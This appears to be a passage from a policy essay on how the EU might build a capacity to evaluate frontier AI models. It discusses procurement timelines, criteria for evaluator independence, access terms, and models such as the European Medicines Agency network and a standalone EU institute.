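In its EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, the European Commission promises only to "support the establishment" of an evaluation capacity in 2027, which it could do by signing a grant agreement in December of that year. Its press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), goes further and says the capacity should be operational in 2027.

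By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not opened the call, and it had announced no budget, eligibility rules or bidders. The money may come from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for putting digital technology into use. On 4 December the Commission announced that the programme would fund new work on cybersecurity and trustworthy AI (*Digital Europe Programme amended to support the deployment of innovative digital capacities*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the evaluation capacity, but it only summarises the changes to the programme.

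Two older funding schemes are easy to mistake for the new one. One is a Horizon Europe call for evaluation methods that would support the AI Office, listed by Ideal-ist (2025), a network that helps applicants for EU research money. Projects start with a basic concept and should end with a method that works in a realistic setting. This research is useful, but it doesn't create a team that can test models in the near term.

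The other scheme is the AI Office's €9 million tender from July 2025. On 5 November 2026, the French consulting and technology company Capgemini (2026) announced that the AI Office had chosen it to lead a consortium for the part of the tender on hacking. Its partners are the consulting firm Wavestone and LNE, a member of INESIA. The consortium will model new hacking risks, build evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and carry out technical assessments at the Office's request.

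ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (2026) suggested that this work could lead to mandatory audits before powerful models go on sale in the EU. The Commission made no such promise in the action plan, and it opened the tender a year before the plan existed.

The contract lets the AI Office order hacking tests from a group that includes a French public body. It also shows how slow EU procurement can be. Bids were due by 25 August 2025, and Capgemini announced its selection more than 14 months later. If the Commission closed the new call in March 2027 and took as long again, the winner would be announced in about May 2028. The Commission may have signed the contract some time before Capgemini's announcement, but a start in 2027 would still require it to move faster than it did on this contract.

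The defensive testing platform is further along. In October, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre were building it and still aimed to finish by the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *EU's cyber agency and research centre are testing Chinese AI models* (2026). Both had also started testing open-weight Chinese models. The Joint Research Centre runs these models on its own secure computers, without special permission from the developers, as part of a wider study of Chinese, American and European models.

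Brussels therefore has some people outside the AI Office who run models themselves. However, a Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the research centre's tests. Neither body has published results. The researchers could still do much of the groundwork for the evaluation capacity, because they already know how to run a large open-weight model securely, which a new testing team would have to learn.

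### Who counts as an independent evaluator?

The Commission has made more progress on deciding who is fit to test models. At an online workshop on 15 July with experts from 19 organisations, the AI Office proposed a system for scoring outside evaluators on qualifications and independence. The Office published a report in October. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that evaluators must understand the risk they study, be skilled in testing, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants were broadly positive but raised concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office may still change the system.

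Scoring evaluators is more useful than passing or failing them, since an evaluator can be excellent at testing AI models' hacking abilities and know nothing about biological viruses. But a single total could hide a serious weakness. A laboratory that gets half its income from one developer shouldn't be able to offset that with a high score for expertise. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent this.

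These criteria apply to evaluators that developers hire under the Code of Practice. When the European Commission announced the workshop, it excluded the experts that it may appoint itself under Article 92. According to ai-act-law.eu, those experts must meet the same criteria as members of the Scientific Panel. A laboratory could therefore qualify to test a model for OpenAI and still have to prove its independence again before testing the same model for the Commission. Letting laboratories use the same evidence for both purposes would save weeks.

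Private evaluators have proposed their own rules. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it. The signatories wanted evaluators to control what they publish, to have no other significant business with frontier AI companies, and to receive no payment that depends on their findings.

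The condition about other business could be awkward for a consortium led by a consultancy. Capgemini has more than 410,000 employees in over 50 countries and probably has commercial ties to at least one large AI developer. The AI Office can manage such conflicts by examining each case, but it would have to repeat the examination for every model.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds serious loopholes in the forum's more detailed standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't address evaluators' hopes of future access. A tester that needs the developer's invitation to test the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

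That last objection applies to public institutes too. AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and the EU evaluation capacity will as well if developers can simply choose another evaluator. The best protection is the AI Office's power to demand access. An evaluator that published an unwelcome result would worry less about not being invited back if the Office could appoint it to test the next model anyway.

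Even an independent evaluator can produce a weak result if it can't examine the model closely enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The Commission could fix much of this by publishing minimum access requirements, such as a version of the model without safeguards and enough days to repeat each test.

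Deeper access to models also creates security problems. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to study a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and discuss how to protect both the evaluator and the developer's secrets when evaluators work remotely. A European tester would often need such protection, because the model would usually stay on the developer's computers.

The AI Office plans to discuss embedded evaluations at a workshop in January 2027. In these evaluations, outside testers get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over a long period. The European Commission has asked experts who should grade such evaluators, what they may publish and how long a company may delay publication. It has also asked how to count work that evaluators can't show because of confidentiality agreements. The answer could matter a great deal to cybersecurity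 agencies like ANSSI and the BSI, whose most relevant experience may be secret.

### Can national bodies take part?

The Commission says the evaluation capacity should build on evaluation know-how in the member states, so it presumably wants national bodies to join. According to the Commission, the AI Office's informal Network of Evaluators already brings together research institutions, companies and public bodies. But attending a workshop doesn't guarantee eligibility for a contract, and the eligibility rules don't exist yet.

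INESIA has no legal personality, so LNE or Inria would have to apply instead. LNE could have a conflict of interest if it joined both the new capacity and Capgemini's consortium. It might test a model for a developer and later have to help the AI Office judge whether that test was good enough. Separate teams would help, but it would be simpler if LNE didn't do both jobs for the same model.

ANSSI could help the Commission choose and supervise private laboratories that test models, as it already does for security products.

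DE-AISI has the opposite problem from LNE. The German government promised that the institute wouldn't act as a regulator, but the Commission wants the evaluation capacity to support the AI Office's regulatory work. German testers could take part if developers know from the start that the Office will get the full report.

Spain's AESIA and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur are poor candidates for the core testing team. They lack the staff, and they supervise products built on the models the team would test. An authority that earned money from testing a developer's model would have trouble investigating a faulty product built on that model.

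### One model, three possible designs

The Commission hasn't said whether the capacity will be one institute, a network or a group of contractors. A hypothetical case shows what each would mean in practice. In March, a Californian developer tells the Commission that training its new model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer plans to launch the model in July, and in June it offers outside testers ten days with a version without safeguards. The AI Office wants to know whether the model can break into a hardened network and whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

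#### A central EU institute

In March the AI Office passes the notice to the institute, which has a standing agreement with the developer. The institute's staff spend the spring updating their test networks and start testing on the first of the ten days. They finish the hacking tests within the ten days and send the same report to the developer and the AI Office a few days later. The Office can then ask the developer to strengthen the safeguards before July.

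The biological test is harder to run. The institute has to ask national governments months in advance for suitable questions or cleared specialists, and any government could refuse on security grounds. Without that help, the institute can use published science, but it may not be able to tell which of the model's answers would help an attacker.

There is also some duplication, because DE-AISI wants access to the same model in the same ten days for its own advice to the German government. The developer might agree to both requests or refuse DE-AISI's.

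The biggest delay comes first, because a permanent EU agency normally needs a law that both Parliament and the member states approve. The Commission proposed the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre in September 2018, and the law passed in May 2021, 32 months later. If a law for an AI institute took as long and the process began in January 2027, it would be ready in autumn 2029. The Joint Research Centre could host a smaller version much sooner, but it would have to follow the Commission's pay and hiring rules.

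#### A network of national bodies with a coordinator

Here the coordinator receives the notice in March and divides the work. It asks German specialists to lead the hacking tests, French specialists to lead the biological tests, and a small team in Lithuania to look for places where the safeguards fail in less common languages. Each team works in its own secure rooms, so France doesn't have to share classified knowledge.

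Negotiating contracts could take longer than the timetable allows. If the developer negotiated with the three teams in turn and each deal took two weeks, the process would take six weeks. If talks began only when the model was nearly ready, the ten days would be over before the last team had signed. A common agreement covering every member of the network would avoid this if the developer accepted it in advance.

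Because the test is secret, the French team may only be able to send the AI Office a summary at the end, which probably wouldn't support a fine. If the team also ran an unclassified version of the test, the AI Office would get evidence it could show the developer.

The coordinator also has to prevent duplication. Germany, France and Italy might all prefer to test models for hacking ability, because they have specialists in it, and nobody might volunteer to test for loss of control. The coordinator can fill that gap if it has money to pay somebody to do the work, but probably not if it can only ask.

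#### Contracted private or academic testers

In this version, the AI Office keeps a list of approved testers, similar to what its scoring system might allow. The developer picks one in April and signs a contract. In June, the tester tests the model using its existing methods and gives the developer a report, which the developer must send to the AI Office with its own report on the model.

This could be the fastest design, because evaluation companies already exist and can hire at market rates. The findings are harder to trust, though, because the developer chose and probably paid the tester. If the Office appointed the tester instead, the firms with the most experience with the developer's models would be most likely to fail its independence check.

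Private testers would usually lack classified knowledge about biological weapons. They may also withhold their test questions from the AI Office because competitors could copy them. Two firms could each use public money to build an expensive test network for hacking evaluations without sharing it. Some duplication is good, as the differing results of AISI and Irregular showed, but the Commission should pay for different tests rather than the same test twice.

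A contracted consortium seems the most likely result in 2027, because the Commission has promised a call for applicants and hasn't proposed a law to create an agency. The consortium could include national laboratories, as Capgemini's consortium does. That would combine the last two designs, and most of their problems would depend on the terms of the Commission's contract.

### How the European Medicines Agency uses national experts

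A network of national agencies can produce a single European decision. In medicines, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has helped one do so since 1995. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug across the EU applies to the EMA, which has no large laboratory of its own. A committee with a member from each EU country appoints two of its members to lead the assessment, and they draw on experts from national medicines agencies.

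The two teams study the company's evidence and write reports. Committee members from other countries comment, and the company has to answer the committee's questions. The committee then adopts one opinion, and the Commission decides whether to authorise the drug. The EMA pays the national agencies from company fees.

If this system were applied to AI, Germany might lead the evaluation of a new model, France might check its work, and the coordinator might send one report to the AI Office. A small country could help discuss the result without building a test network. A fixed fee would let developers share the cost without paying for a particular answer.

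The EMA has shown that it can do much of its work before a company applies for authorisation, even though its standard procedure looks too slow for AI testing. That procedure takes up to 210 days, not counting the time a company needs to answer questions, while AI testers may have only days before a launch. The agency began a "rolling review" of BioNTech and Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine on 6 October 2020, before the trials had finished. The companies applied for authorisation on 1 December, and the committee recommended the vaccine on 21 December.

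AI evaluators could do something similar. A developer could let them test unfinished versions of a model during training, and they would use the last ten days to look for changes. They couldn't rely too much on the early results, because later training can add new abilities or weaken safeguards. But their test environments and contracts would be ready.

Two differences are harder to overcome. A drug company has to give the assessors what they need because it can't sell its product without authorisation, whereas a frontier developer doesn't need the EU evaluation capacity's approval for anything. Medicines assessors also mostly examine documents, which a company can easily send to two countries. AI evaluators need a working model, which the developer may not want several national governments to have at once.

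The medicines network also had plenty of trained people when it lost its British members. Before Brexit, the EMA reassigned more than 370 medicines from British assessors to colleagues in the remaining countries. Europe's strongest public body for AI testing is again British. This time, no group of experienced EU agencies is ready to do AISI's work, and a coordinator can organise experts only if member states have hired them.

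### LNE's pilot for Union testing facilities

A second precedent, closer to AI but less ambitious, is the pilot that LNE leads for Union AI testing facilities. These laboratories would help authorities throughout the EU check AI products. The Commission can give this role to an existing public laboratory, which then also develops new methods of analysis.

If a Lithuanian authority suspects that a medical AI system gives worse results for older patients, for example, it could ask LNE to test the system. Lithuania wouldn't need its own laboratory, and authorities elsewhere could use the same method. This works well for products already on sale, because inspectors can normally obtain the product and have time to repeat the test.

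To test frontier models, the facilities would need pre-release access, simulated networks for hacking tests and specialists in biological weapons. Product testing doesn't normally involve any of these. The pilot is therefore evidence that a national laboratory can work for the whole EU, but weaker evidence that it can handle a model like Mythos.

### Should the EU have its own AI safety institute?

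Some people want Europe to go further than a contracted consortium. A permanent EU institute would be one way to provide the independent checks on developers' claims that civil society groups requested in their open letter. It could sign agreements in its own name and keep its specialists when a contract ended. Its strongest advantage over national institutes is that it could give all 27 governments the same warning on the same day.

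Researchers have also called for a "CERN for AI", a large shared laboratory modelled on the European physics centre near Geneva. In many versions, it would build advanced models as well as make them safer. Evaluators could then study a model without asking an American company for access, but the project would be much larger than an evaluation body. The Commission estimates in its action plan that European frontier AI will need hundreds of billions of euros of investment, more than a thousand times the annual budget proposed for Germany's institute. A laboratory that built its own models would also compete with the companies it tested. Europe can set up an evaluator before deciding whether to build such a laboratory.

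A central institute could take scarce specialists from the bodies that already need them, particularly the AI Office. Separate national institutes, however, would compete for the same people and need more of them in total.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for companies to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let them report where they disagree. A single official institute could discourage this if developers treated its report as the only one they needed. The EU could avoid that by requiring more than one evaluator for the most dangerous capabilities.

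Industry has been more cautious about outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, argued that they can complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because a company's own staff know its systems best. This is true, but it's a weak argument against an EU institute, since nobody proposes that developers stop testing their own models. The association also accepted that outsiders bring independence and may notice problems that insiders miss. By September 2026, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, frontier companies were calling for outside evaluators to work inside them.

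A harder objection is that the EU already has the AI Office, and a separate institute would give developers one more European body to deal with. But developers may speak more openly to scientists than to officials who can fine them, especially if the institute publishes in advance what it will report to the Office.

A permanent institute looks worthwhile on balance, but it can't be ready by 2027 and shouldn't delay the consortium. The Commission could prepare for it in the contract it is about to offer, by giving the EU the right to reuse the consortium's test networks, code and standing agreements with developers. A later institute could then start with them. If the consortium's members kept everything, Europe would have to pay for much of it again when the contract ended.
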